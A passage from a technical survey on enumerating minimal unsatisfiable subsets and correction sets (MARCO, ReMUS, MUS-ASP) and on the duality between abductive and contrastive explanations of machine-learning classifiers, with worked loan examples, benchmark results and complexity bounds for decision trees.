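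MARCO uses the second solver as an oracle, a black box that only has to return yes or no, so the constraints can be of any type for which such a solver exists. Any program that finds a single MUS can replace the simple version of Shrink above.

Liffiton and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on the software example, where each of the four clauses can be relaxed: install the editor; do not install the editor; the editor needs the library; do not install the library.

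| Round | Seed | Consistent? | Output | Clause added to the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2,4} | no | MUS {1,2} | $\neg p_1 \vee \neg p_2$ |
| 2 | {3} | yes | MCS {2,4} | $p_2 \vee p_4$ |
| 3 | {2} | yes | MCS {1} | $p_1$ |
| 4 | {1,4} | yes | MCS {2,3} | $p_2 \vee p_3$ |
| 5 | {1,3,4} | no | MUS {1,3,4} | $\neg p_1 \vee \neg p_3 \vee \neg p_4$ |
| 6 | none | | | |

In round 2, Grow can add clause 1 to the seed {3}, but then it cannot add clause 2 or clause 4. The result is {1,3}, and the remaining clauses form the MCS {2,4}. By round 6, a solution of the map would have to contain clause 1, so it could not contain clause 2. It would then have to contain both 3 and 4, which the last clause in the table forbids.

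### Why both lists are complete

Any seed is a solution of the map, so it contains no known MUS and does not lie inside any known maximal satisfiable subset. If the seed is inconsistent, Shrink returns a MUS inside it, which must be new. If the seed is consistent, Grow returns a maximal satisfiable subset containing it. This subset must also be new, as must its complement, which is an MCS. Each seed therefore adds a new set to one of the two lists, and the algorithm terminates because there are finitely many such sets.

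Suppose the algorithm terminates without finding some MUS $M$. No other MUS lies inside $M$, so $M$ satisfies every clause that came from a MUS. $M$ is also inconsistent, so it cannot lie inside a consistent set and therefore satisfies every clause that came from an MCS. $M$ is then a solution of the map, but the algorithm terminates only when the map has no solution.

Suppose instead that an MCS is missing, and let $S$ be the maximal satisfiable subset that is its complement. $S$ is consistent, so it contains no MUS. It is maximal, so it does not lie inside any other satisfiable subset. $S$ is then a solution of the map, which is again a contradiction. $\blacksquare$

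Every round except the last outputs exactly one new set, so listing $k$ MUSes and $m$ MCSes takes $k + m + 1$ rounds. The software example has two MUSes and three MCSes, so it takes six rounds whichever seeds the SAT solver returns.

The last round finds no seed, which means every set that hits all the known MCSes contains a known MUS. This is the same kind of completeness check as for the dolphin rules.

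### The number of oracle calls

Let $n$ be the number of relaxable constraints. A round with a seed of size $s$ takes one search for a solution of the map and one consistency test of the seed. It then runs either Shrink, which takes $s$ more tests, or Grow, which takes $n - s$. Each round takes at most $n + 1$ tests, and the last round takes none, so the whole run takes at most $(k + m)(n + 1)$ tests. The run in the table takes 19 tests, and the bound is 25.

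The bound for each result is modest, but there can be a huge number of results. No MUS contains another, so by Sperner's theorem, $n$ constraints can have at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ MUSes. For 20 constraints, the limit is 184,756.

Practical versions of Shrink need far fewer tests. When a solver finds a set inconsistent, it can often return a smaller subset that is already inconsistent, and Shrink can discard all the other constraints at once. Shrink can also keep, without a test, any constraint that MARCO has already found to be an MCS by itself, because such a constraint is in every MUS, just as a feature that forms a CXp by itself is in every AXp.

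Finding a seed is a SAT problem, so it can take exponential time. Bailey and Stuckey's algorithm has a better guarantee if it computes hitting sets with Fredman and Khachiyan's 1996 method, whose worst-case running time is subexponential in the size of the output. In practice, the map is rarely the bottleneck. In experiments with the basic version of MARCO, Shrink and Grow together took over 80% of the running time on average.

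### Minimal and maximal seeds

MARCO is correct with any seeds, but the choice of seed affects the number of tests and the order of the results.

One option is to use a minimal solution of the map as the seed, meaning one that stops being a solution if any constraint is removed. Clauses from MUSes only require some constraint to be absent, so removing a constraint can only violate a clause from an MCS. The seed is therefore a minimal hitting set of the MCSes found so far. As in Bailey and Stuckey's algorithm, removing any constraint from it leaves a known MCS unhit, so the remaining constraints are consistent. If the seed is inconsistent, it is therefore already a MUS and needs no shrinking.

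The opposite option is to use a maximal solution as the seed, so that no constraint can be added without violating a clause. The seed's complement is then a minimal hitting set of the MUSes found so far. Any added constraint would violate a clause from one of those MUSes, so the larger set would contain that MUS and be inconsistent. A consistent maximal seed is therefore a maximal satisfiable subset, and its complement is an MCS, so the seed does not need to be grown.

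SAT solvers can produce maximal seeds with little extra computation. The solver alternates between guessing the value of a variable and working out what follows, and MARCO sets it to guess "true" every time. A variable is then false only if the clauses and earlier guesses force it, so no constraint can be added to the seed without violating the clauses.

Minimal seeds tend to produce MCSes first because small sets are more likely to be consistent. Minimal seeds never need Shrink, but each MCS can take up to $n + 1$ tests. Maximal seeds tend to produce MUSes first because large sets are more likely to be inconsistent. Maximal seeds never need Grow, and each MCS takes only one test.

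| | Minimal seeds | Maximal seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual early output | MCSes | MUSes |
| Tests for each MUS | 1 | at most $n + 1$ |
| Tests for each MCS | at most $n + 1$ | 1 |
| Tests for the whole run, at most | $k + m(n+1)$ | $m + k(n+1)$ |

On the four software clauses, maximal seeds reduce the number of tests from 19 to 12. With minimal seeds, the search can follow the same path as Bailey and Stuckey's algorithm, which takes 14 tests.

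The difference can be much larger. Suppose that 20 constraints form a single MUS, so each constraint is an MCS by itself. With maximal seeds, the first seed is the full set, and Shrink takes 20 tests to confirm that no constraint can be removed. The MCSes then take one test each, for a total of 41. With minimal seeds, MARCO starts from the empty set and has to grow a satisfiable subset 20 times before it reaches the MUS, for a total of 231 tests. In general, a minimal hitting set of $j$ sets has at most $j$ elements, so with minimal seeds MARCO cannot find a MUS of size $j$ until it has found at least $j$ MCSes.

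Maximal seeds also help with the 20 separate contradictions of three clauses each, where CAMUS would take years to output its first MUS. A maximal seed leaves out one clause from each contradiction found so far and includes every other clause, so each of the first 20 rounds finds a new MUS, with at most 1,030 tests in total. But MARCO cannot rule out more MUSes until it has found all 3.5 billion MCSes, one per round.

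A user who mainly wants MCSes may prefer minimal seeds, and some tools let the user choose. CPMpy, a Python library for modelling constraint problems, includes MARCO with an option that favours large seeds. Its documentation recommends this option for finding MUSes.

A third kind of seed, a minimum-size hitting set of the known MCSes, is useful for finding a smallest MUS. The first inconsistent seed of this kind is a smallest MUS, because every MUS hits all the known MCSes and so has at least as many elements as the seed. However, finding each seed requires solving an optimization problem.

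### Results on real formulas

Liffiton and Malik compared MARCO with CAMUS and with Bailey and Stuckey's Dualize and Advance on 300 contradictory Boolean formulas from a 2011 solver competition. They ran each algorithm for up to an hour per formula.

| | CAMUS | Dualize and Advance | MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with all MUSes found | 41 | 24 | 25 |
| Formulas with at least one MUS found | 113 | 51 | 244 |

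Once CAMUS reached its second phase, it was much faster than MARCO. It output over a million MUSes on more than 50 formulas, while MARCO passed 100,000 on only one. Dualize and Advance usually ran out of memory because it stored so many hitting sets.

The 2015 comparison used the same formulas, the largest of which had 16 million clauses, and a new implementation of MARCO with maximal seeds. MARCO found at least two MUSes on 235 formulas, while the CAMUS variant from the previous section, which deletes clauses to save time, did so on 58. MARCO found more than 100 MUSes on 137 formulas, and the variant did so on 28.

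On about 30 formulas, however, minimal seeds produced more MUSes within the hour than maximal seeds did, because avoiding Shrink saved more time than finding the additional MCSes took. On about 20 formulas, one of the two versions of CAMUS beat MARCO, in some cases finding millions of MUSes before MARCO had finished its first call to Shrink.

### Fewer and cheaper tests

Most later improvements reduce the work of getting from a seed to a MUS. TOME, a 2016 algorithm by Bendík and colleagues, builds a chain of unexplored subsets, each with one more constraint than the last. Consistency can change only once along the chain, so binary search can find the change in a chain of 1,000 sets with about 10 tests. The smallest inconsistent set on the chain may still contain unnecessary constraints, and TOME shrinks it only if this looks quick. The method works well when shrinking is slow, but on Boolean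 formulas, where shrinking is fast, searching the chains takes more time than it saves.

In ReMUS, a 2018 algorithm from the same group, Bendík and colleagues use recursion to make the seeds smaller. After shrinking a seed to a MUS, the algorithm chooses a subset of the seed that contains the MUS and has 90% as many constraints as the seed, then searches it for more MUSes. Each level of recursion repeats this with a smaller set, so Shrink has fewer constraints to remove. When a set has no unexplored subsets left, the algorithm returns to the level above.

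The recursion works because a MUS of part of a formula is also a MUS of the whole formula, which is not always true of MCSes. In the software example, removing clause 3 alone resolves the contradiction within {1,3,4}, but clauses 1 and 2 still contradict each other in the full formula. ReMUS therefore outputs only MUSes, so it cannot simply replace MARCO when both lists are needed.

With an hour per instance, ReMUS found more MUSes than MARCO on 162 Boolean formulas and fewer on 76. Its lead was larger on constraints from richer logics, such as linear arithmetic, where it found more on 118 instances and fewer on 15. Consistency tests tend to take longer in these logics and shrinking methods are less advanced, so reducing the number of tests matters more. On Boolean formulas for which both algorithms found at least 750 MUSes, MARCO was faster on average for the first three minutes and ReMUS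 was faster afterward.

### Symmetry

Some problems have many MUSes that differ only in the names of interchangeable parts. Suppose four pigeons each need a hole, but there are only two holes and each can hold one pigeon. Any three pigeons are too many, so there are four MUSes, each containing the requirements for three pigeons and the limits on both holes. Given one of these MUSes, the other three can be found by swapping pigeons.

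Bleukx, Verhaeghe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation*, use this idea in a version of MARCO called Lex-MARCO. A separate tool first detects which constraints are interchangeable. Lex-MARCO then adds clauses to the map that order these constraints, so that a seed can include pigeon 2 only if it includes pigeon 1, and so on. At the end, it applies the symmetries to the MUSes found to recover the full list. The ordering clauses must go in the map because adding them to the problem itself could create MUSes that the original problem does not have.

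Lex-MARCO listed every MUS for 197 of 272 instances within an hour, compared with 112 for ordinary MARCO. Its hour included the time to detect symmetries and recover the full list. The instances were pigeonhole problems, chess-queen placements and packing problems, all chosen for their symmetry, so the gain on typical formulas would probably be smaller. When neither algorithm finished, ordinary MARCO sometimes listed more MUSes, because Lex-MARCO ran out of time before or while recovering the full list.

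Explanations can have the same kind of symmetry. For the loan applicant with all four features, the decision stays the same if we swap steady income with low debt, swap guarantor with collateral, or exchange the two pairs. These swaps turn the AXp {1,2} into {3,4} and the CXp {1,3} into the other three CXps, so we can recover all six explanations from one of each kind.

### Answer-set solvers

Answer set programming is a way of stating a problem as logical rules and leaving the search to a general solver. For rules that only list alternatives, the solutions, called answer sets, are minimal, meaning that making any true statement false would break a rule. This is also the requirement for a minimal hitting set. In *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets*, Kabir and Meel (2025) turn each set in a collection into one rule. For the MCSes {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}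 of the software example, the rules are "1", "2 or 3" and "2 or 4", and the answer sets are the two MUSes, {1,2} and {1,3,4}.

Their tool, MinHit-ASP, performs dualization, as the second phase of CAMUS does, so it must start from a complete list of one kind. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it found all the minimal hitting sets for 1,948 of about 3,000 collections, compared with 1,846 for Hitman, the best of the existing tools they tested. Large collections remain difficult, and MinHit-ASP finished 120 of the 260 that had at least 100,000 sets.

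Kabir and Meel also applied answer set programming to the contradictory formula itself. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) describes their tool MUS-ASP, which encodes a Boolean formula so that the answer sets correspond to its contradictory subsets. The solver then looks for the minimal ones (MUSes) directly, without a separate shrinking step. With an hour per formula, MUS-ASP found more MUSes than MARCO on 555 formulas and fewer on 86. ReMUS ranked slightly behind MARCO on average here, so ReMUS's earlier advantage does not hold on every set of benchmarks.

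In a separate benchmark, MUS-ASP also listed every MUS for 925 formulas. CountMUST, which counts MUSes without listing them, finished on 887 of the same formulas. But MUS-ASP does poorly on large formulas, and on 85 of them it found no MUSes while MARCO found at least one. Kabir and Meel therefore recommend a hybrid that uses MUS-ASP for formulas with fewer than 5,000 clauses and an older algorithm such as MARCO for the rest. MUS-ASP also requires a Boolean formula written as clauses, whereas MARCO needs only an oracle that answers yes or no.

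## The relation reaches machine learning, 2019 and 2020

The first version of the duality for classifiers came from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example differs so little from an ordinary input that a person might not notice, yet the model classifies it differently. Researchers had seen signs of a connection between adversarial examples and explanations in experiments. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved one for a model's behaviour over all possible inputs. A year later, the same three researchers and Nicholas Asher proved the duality for single decisions by turning each decision into a contradictory formula.

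### Explanations that break counterexamples

The 2019 paper works with feature values, such as "length 4", instead of features alone. An absolute explanation of a class is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input that has them. A counterexample to the class is a minimal set that guarantees a different class. Two sets *break* each other if they give different values to the same feature.

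For example, under the dolphin rules from earlier, an animal is a dolphin unless it has gills or has both few teeth and length 4. The possible lengths are 3, 4 and 5. For the class "not a dolphin", the two lists are as follows.

| Absolute explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
| gills | no gills, many teeth |
| few teeth, length 4 | no gills, length 3 |
| | no gills, length 5 |

Every explanation breaks every counterexample, meaning that the two disagree about at least one feature. Otherwise, some animal could have all the values in both, and it would have to be both a dolphin and not a dolphin.

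Each list also determines the other. Suppose a consistent set of values breaks every explanation of a class. An input with these values matches none of the explanations. But every input in the class matches at least one, which we can find by starting with all the input's values and removing the unnecessary ones. The input must therefore be in a different class. So the counterexamples are exactly the minimal consistent sets that break every explanation. Swapping explanations and counterexamples in this argument shows how to get the explanations from the counterexamples.

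In the table, "gills" breaks all three counterexamples. Without it, we have to contradict each of "many teeth", "length 3" and "length 5", which we can do with "few teeth" and "length 4". Contradicting "length 3" with "length 5" and "length 5" with "length 3" would require an animal to have two lengths, so the sets must be consistent, which ordinary hitting sets need not be.

As with hitting sets, an incomplete list of counterexamples can produce false explanations. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey uses the same example but omits the third counterexample. The set "few teeth, length 5" breaks the other two but is not a valid explanation, because an animal with few teeth, length 5 and no gills is a dolphin.

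With a complete list of counterexamples, we can also find the nearest adversarial example for any input. We choose the counterexample closest to the input and change only the input values that disagree with it. Choosing the closest one requires a measure of distance between inputs, although the duality does not depend on one.

Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the relation on small neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 6. The images came from the standard MNIST collection, with every pixel converted to black or white. Whole images had too many explanations and counterexamples, so the researchers let only a small patch of pixels vary. They chose patches they expected to be crucial for telling the digits apart.

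For an image of a 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, there were 20 explanations of one black pixel each. The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, so exactly one of the 1,048,576 ways to colour the patch makes the network output "6". For a 6 with a patch of seven pixels, there were seven explanations of one white pixel each, and the only counterexample made the whole patch black. These two images illustrate the theorem, but such small patches show little about how the method would perform on a full image.

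### From the whole model to one decision

Absolute explanations and counterexamples are the same for every input, so they do not directly explain one person's result. In the loan example, approval has two absolute explanations, steady income with low debt (features 1 and 2) and a guarantor with collateral (features 3 and 4). An applicant who has everything except a guarantor matches only the first, so the only AXp is {1,2}. In general, the AXps of a decision are the absolute explanations that the instance matches.

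Counterexamples take more work, because the instance may already have some of their values. The applicant without a guarantor has to change only the values that differ.

| Counterexample to approval | Features this applicant would change |
|---|---|
| no steady income, no guarantor | {1} |
| no steady income, no collateral | {1,4} |
| high debt, no guarantor | {2} |
| high debt, no collateral | {2,4} |

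The minimal sets in the second column are {1} and {2}, which are this applicant's CXps. The same procedure works for any model, but explaining one decision requires every counterexample for the whole model. The 2019 theorem also does not mention CXps. It relates sets of values across the whole input space and does not state that the AXps and CXps of one decision are each other's minimal hitting sets.

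### A decision as a contradictory formula

The 2020 paper that closed this gap is the one that introduced the duality at the start, *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. Its conference version is *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020). For an instance $(\mathbf{v}, c)$, it sets up the following constraints:

$$\text{hard: } \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c \qquad\qquad \text{relaxable: } x_1 = v_1,\ \dots,\ x_m = v_m.$$

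The hard constraint requires the model to predict a class other than $c$, and the relaxable constraints set each feature to its value in the instance $\mathbf{v}$. Together they are contradictory, because the model predicts $c$ for $\mathbf{v}$.

A MUS is a minimal set of feature values that contradicts "the model predicts something else". Such a set guarantees $c$, so it is an AXp. An MCS is a minimal set of feature values whose removal makes another class possible, so it is a CXp. The duality for one decision then follows from Reiter's theorem.

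For the applicant with all four good features, the hard constraint says that the bank refuses:

$$(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2) \wedge (\neg x_3 \vee \neg x_4).$$

The relaxable constraints require $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ to be true. The set {1,2} is a MUS because a steady income and low debt together violate the first clause. The set {1,3} is an MCS because dropping both values lets us satisfy both clauses, while dropping only one leaves a clause violated.

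The reduction can also be read as fault diagnosis. Each feature is a component that "works" if it keeps its value, and the observation is that the model predicted another class. The minimal conflict sets are the AXps, and the diagnoses are the CXps. Marques-Silva concedes that this can seem somewhat artificial, since the observed prediction did not actually occur. The theorem still applies, because it requires only that the observation contradict the assumption that every component works.

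When we free the features in a CXp, the features that keep their values form a maximal satisfiable subset. Some authors call this fixed part a "contrastive explanation". *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, does this, so its contrastive explanations are maximal instead of minimal.

The reduction requires a solver that can handle the model written in logic. It also requires that adding constraints never removes a contradiction, which holds for ordinary logic and arithmetic. The hard constraint allows any class other than $c$, so explanations aimed at one chosen class need separate treatment, which a later section covers.

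The duality gave researchers many existing algorithms to use. Ignatiev and colleagues describe theirs as the first to list AXps. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) calls the duality a stepping stone for listing explanations and notes that advances in computing MUSes and MCSes are easy to adapt.

### A run on the loan example

The algorithm in the 2020 paper is a version of MARCO that uses minimum-size seeds. Each round has these steps:

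1. Find a minimum-size set of features that hits every CXp found so far and does not contain a known AXp. This set is the candidate.
2. Ask the oracle whether fixing the candidate's features guarantees the class.
3. If it does, output the candidate as an AXp. The candidate needs no shrinking, because it is a minimal seed.
4. If it does not, free all the features outside the candidate, shrink that set to a CXp, and output it.

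The algorithm stops when no candidates remain. If several candidates have the same size, the solver may choose any of them. Here is one possible run for the applicant with all four good features.

| Round | Candidate | Does it guarantee approval? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | no | CXp {2,4} |
| 2 | {2} | no | CXp {1,4} |
| 3 | {4} | no | CXp {2,3} |
| 4 | {1,2} | yes | AXp {1,2} |
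| 5 | {2,4} | no | CXp {1,3} |
| 6 | {3,4} | yes | AXp {3,4} |
| 7 | none | | |

In round 1, no features are fixed, so the bank can refuse. The algorithm then tries fixing each feature in turn. A refusal is still possible with feature 1 fixed, so it stays fixed. Fixing feature 2 as well would guarantee approval, so it must stay free. Feature 3 can be fixed, because an applicant with high debt and no collateral would still be refused. Feature 4 must stay free, which leaves the CXp {2,4}.

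By round 4, three sets of two features hit all the known CXps: {1,2}, {2,4} and {3,4}. {1,2} and {3,4} are AXps, but {2,4} is not, because low debt and collateral do not guarantee approval. When the algorithm tests {2,4} in round 5, it finds the missing CXp {1,3}, which {2,4} does not hit. In round 7, any set that hits all four CXps contains {1,2} or {3,4}, so both lists are complete.

The run takes 18 oracle calls, six to test candidates and 12 to shrink CXps. Testing all 16 subsets of the four features would have taken fewer calls. But each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, while the number of calls the algorithm makes depends mainly on the number of explanations.

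Marques-Silva gives a more general version that accepts any seed, and runs it twice on the tic-tac-toe tree, where the only AXp is {3,5} and the CXps are {3} and {5}. If the first seed frees every feature, the algorithm finds both CXps and then the AXp. If the first seed fixes every feature, it finds the AXp first.

A user who wants only CXps can use a simpler algorithm. It blocks each CXp it finds, as CAMUS blocks each MCS, and then searches for another. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no such direct method for AXps, so their algorithm also finds CXps even when the user asks only for AXps.

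### Why one CXp can take fewer oracle calls than one AXp

An algorithm can find one CXp with a number of oracle calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of features, $m$. Every method Ignatiev and colleagues knew for finding one AXp needs a number of calls proportional to $m$ in the worst case.

To find a CXp, we can check whether changing at most $k$ features of the instance can change its predicted class. Binary search finds the smallest $k$ for which it can. For an image with 784 pixels, this takes about ten checks. The features changed at that $k$ form a CXp of minimum size, because if a smaller set were enough, $k$ would be smaller. That size is also a measure of robustness, since it is the smallest number of features that have to change to flip the prediction.

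A single call is enough for each $k$ because the solver can search for the features to change and their new values together. The equivalent question for an AXp is whether some set of at most $k$ features guarantees the class. An ordinary SAT solver cannot answer it in one search, for the same reason that CAMUS computes MCSes before MUSes.

Methods for finding an abductive explanation (AXp) test one set of features at a time. Suppose the only AXp is the full set of $m$ features. To confirm that it is minimal, we must test each of the $m$ sets that leave out one feature, because the result for one set does not determine the result for another. Some methods use fewer tests by trying to remove many features at once, but this does not help when every feature is necessary.

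CXps have this advantage only if the question to the oracle can include the limit $k$. If the oracle can only test whether a given set of features guarantees the class, shrinking takes one call per feature for either kind of explanation. In *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, Marques-Silva and Janota (2014) treat finding a MUS and finding an MCS as cases of finding a minimal set with an upward-closed property, and the same shrinking loop solves both. Fewer calls do not always take less time, because a limit on the number of changes can make each call harder.

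### Boosted trees on six datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their algorithm on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees to choose a class. They trained the models with XGBoost, using 50 trees per class and at most three tests on any path through a tree. Larger models were not significantly more accurate on these datasets. The oracle was Z3, an SMT solver, which can reason about arithmetic as well as true-or-false statements. A MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many constraints as possible, found the minimum-size candidates.

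Adult contains census data for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Lending is for predicting which loans will go bad, German for rating credit risks, and Spambase for detecting spam. Recidivism and Compas concern reoffending. The algorithm listed every AXp and CXp for every instance. Except for the number of instances, the figures in the table are averages per instance, with the maximum in parentheses for calls and seconds.

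| Dataset | Instances | AXps | Features in an AXp | CXps | Features in a CXp | Oracle calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 88.4 (581) | 1.4 (13.1) |
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 15.8 (73) | 0.1 (0.8) |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 157.4 (1,426) | 1.0 (8.9) |
| Compas | 778 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 27.3 (134) | 0.1 (0.5) |
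| German | 1,000 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 748.2 (7,829) | 16.9 (193.0) |
| Spambase | 2,344 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 75.2 (353) | 2.9 (23.1) |

In total, the algorithm found 448,738 explanations for 17,811 instances in just under ten hours. Each explanation took between four and six oracle calls on average, and calls averaged less than 0.04 seconds on every dataset.

The number of CXps can be exponential in the number of AXps, as with the bank that had 20 routes to approval. On every dataset here, there were more CXps than AXps in total, but fewer than twice as many. The algorithm must find both lists in full before it can stop, so a huge list of CXps would have made even a short list of AXps slow to complete.

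CXps were also smaller on average, and many contained only one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them because smaller explanations are easier to understand. But a typical decision from the German model has 67 CXps and 59 AXps, which is a lot to read even if each one is short.

These results show that listing every explanation was practical for small models of tabular data. Difficulty varied a lot even at this scale, and one instance from the German dataset took over three minutes. For Spambase, the researchers kept only ten words per email, chosen for their influence on a separate random forest, because the full dataset would have been too demanding.

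### Small CXps and SHAP scores on digit images

A second set of experiments used MNIST images with 784 pixels, each in one of 16 shades. The researchers used a constraint solver to find CXps in order of size, without trying to list every explanation. They then compared the pixels in the smallest CXps with the pixels that SHAP scored highest.

One model was trained to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image-generating neural network. It had 100 trees of depth 6 and classified 80% of the test images correctly. For a real 6, most of the pixels that SHAP and XGBoost's own importance scores highlighted were CXps of size one, so changing any one of them could make the model classify the image as fake. Some of these pixels were at the edge of the image. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there, while real digits rarely did, and the model had learned to rely on this flaw.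 For a fake 6, the smallest CXps had three pixels.

SHAP had also highlighted the edge pixels, but without showing why they mattered. A CXp of size one gives a precise reason, because changing its pixel alone can flip the prediction. That pixel is also in every AXp.

The other model distinguished 3s from 5s using 50 trees of depth 3, and was right on 97% of the test images. To measure the overlap for each model, the researchers took 100 random images and collected the pixels that appeared in each image's 100 smallest CXps. They took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP scores, positive or negative, and counted how many pixels were in both sets.

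| Task | Pixels in the 100 smallest CXps, on average | Overlap with SHAP's top pixels | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake | 60 | 40% | 8% |
| 3 or 5 | 38 | 60% | 5% |

The last column assumes that each method picks pixels at random from all 784. Ignatiev and colleagues make a similar comparison and call the correlation significant. The overlap is clearly greater than this baseline, but the baseline is too low. A pixel that no tree tests cannot be in any CXp, and SHAP should not give it a high score either. Each tree in the 3-or-5 model has depth 3 and so at most seven tests. The model therefore has at most 350 tests and uses at most 350 pixels, possibly far fewer. If it used only 100, chance would give an overlap of 38%. Some of the agreement therefore comes from both methods leaving out the same unused pixels.

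The overlap also does not validate SHAP's scores, because it does not reflect the order of the pixels within each set or whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction. The two methods measure different things. A pixel can be a CXp if just one of its 15 other shades flips the prediction, even if that shade is rare in real images, while SHAP estimates how much the pixel contributes to the model's output.

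A lack of overlap also does not show that SHAP is wrong. About 60% of its top pixels in the first task, and 40% in the second, were not in any of the 100 smallest CXps, but they could be in larger ones. Showing that a pixel is irrelevant would require ruling it out of every CXp, and the researchers stopped listing CXps long before they had found them all.

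## Which models allow a fast full list, 2021 to 2023

The 2020 experiments listed every explanation for small boosted trees, but the duality does not guarantee that this is practical for other models. From 2021, researchers worked out which kinds of model have such a guarantee. The answer depends on whether the task is to find one explanation, to find another when we already have some, or to find them all, since one of these can be easy and another very hard for the same model.

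When a decision has exponentially many explanations, no algorithm can list them all in time polynomial in the size of the model. Researchers therefore often measure running time against the combined size of the model and the list. An algorithm is output-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in this combined size.

### One rule with a short list and a long one

Suppose the bank has $n$ routes to approval, each with its own two conditions:

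$$\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \text{approve} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee \dots \vee (x_{2n-1} \wedge x_{2n}).$$

An applicant who meets every condition has $n$ AXps and $2^n$ CXps, as in the earlier example with 20 routes. An applicant who meets none has $n$ CXps, because completing any one route would be enough for approval. Refusal is guaranteed only if at least one condition on each route stays unmet, so each AXp takes one condition from each route, and there are $2^n$ AXps.

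| Applicant | Decision | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| meets every condition | approve | $n$ | $2^n$ |
| meets no condition | refuse | $2^n$ | $n$ |

With 20 routes, the refused applicant has 20 CXps and 1,048,576 AXps. An applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan needs the 20 CXps. An algorithm like MARCO would also list the million AXps, because it has to complete both lists before it stops.

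### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. One tree for the original loan rule tests for steady income first. If the applicant has it, the tree tests debt and approves the loan if the debt is low. In all other cases, it tests for a guarantor and then for collateral, and approves only if the applicant has both. The tree has seven leaves, four of which refuse the loan.

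An approval becomes a refusal only if the applicant's features lead to a refusal leaf. For each such leaf, the features whose current values conflict with the path to it must change, and these features form one candidate CXp.

| Path to a refusing leaf | Candidate for the applicant with everything | Candidate for the applicant without a guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| no income, no guarantor | {1,3} | {1} |
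| no income, guarantor, no collateral | {1,4} | {1,3,4} |
| income, high debt, no guarantor | {2,3} | {2} |
| income, high debt, guarantor, no collateral | {2,4} | {2,3,4} |

For the applicant with everything, all four candidates are CXps. For the applicant without a guarantor, {1,3,4} contains {1} and {2,3,4} contains {2}, so we discard the larger sets and keep {1} and {2} as the CXps. In *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) used this argument to prove that we can list all the CXps for any decision tree in polynomial time.

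By the same argument, a decision cannot have more CXps than the tree has leaves that predict other classes. Any tree for the rule with 20 routes must therefore have at least 1,048,576 leaves that predict refusal, one for each CXp of the applicant who meets every condition.

A decision graph is like a tree except that several branches can lead to the same node. It can represent the same rule with only 40 tests, because an applicant who fails on one route moves on to the same next test whichever condition was missing. Huang and colleagues showed that finding one AXp or one CXp takes polynomial time for decision graphs too. To check whether freeing some features can change the class, we explore the graph from the root. At a test of a fixed feature, we follow only the branch that matches the instance, and at a test of a free feature, we follow every branch. Assuming no path contains contradictory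 tests, the class can change if we reach a leaf with a different class. But the list of CXps can now be exponentially longer than the description of the model, so a fast full list is no longer guaranteed.

A small tree can have a huge number of AXps. Suppose the bank goes through the 20 routes in order until it finds one whose first condition the applicant meets, then decides by that route's other condition alone. A tree with 41 leaves can represent this rule. If an applicant meets none of the conditions, the CXps are again the 20 pairs, and there are 1,048,576 AXps.

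We don't need to write out such a long list to find which features are relevant to a tree's decision. A feature lies in some AXp exactly when it lies in some CXp, so we can find the relevant features from the tree's CXps in polynomial time.

### From the CXps to the AXps

The AXps for a tree are the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, so once we have all the CXps, computing the AXps is a dualization problem. Huang and colleagues point out that Fredman and Khachiyan's 1996 algorithms solve it in quasi-polynomial time.

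These algorithms take a collection of sets and a list of some of its minimal hitting sets, and test whether the list is complete. They choose a feature and split the problem into two smaller ones, which they test in the same way. A hitting set with the feature only has to hit the sets that do not contain it. A hitting set without the feature has to hit what is left of every set after the feature is deleted. If the list is incomplete, the algorithms can return a missing hitting set, so listing all $k$ hitting sets takes $k + 1$ tests.

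The faster of the two algorithms runs in time

$$N^{O(\log N / \log\log N)},$$

where $N$ is the total size of the collection and the list. The exponent grows with $N$, so this is not polynomial, but it grows slowly. Ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, the exponent is about 3 when $N$ is a thousand and 4.6 when $N$ is a million.

Implementations usually run much faster than the theory guarantees, which suggested that a better analysis might prove the algorithms polynomial. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (Elbassioni, 2026) proves that they are not. For the simpler algorithm, the hard inputs come from nesting the loan rule inside itself. We start with the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$", put four separate copies of it in place of the loan rule's four features, and repeat the process with the result. After four repetitions,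 there are 512 features. The collection and its complete list of hitting sets together contain about 3.2 billion sets, but the algorithm makes more than $10^{20}$ recursive calls. The bounds apply only to the original versions of the two algorithms, which re-solve a subproblem each time it comes up, so a different algorithm could still be polynomial.

#### Why trees are as hard as the general problem

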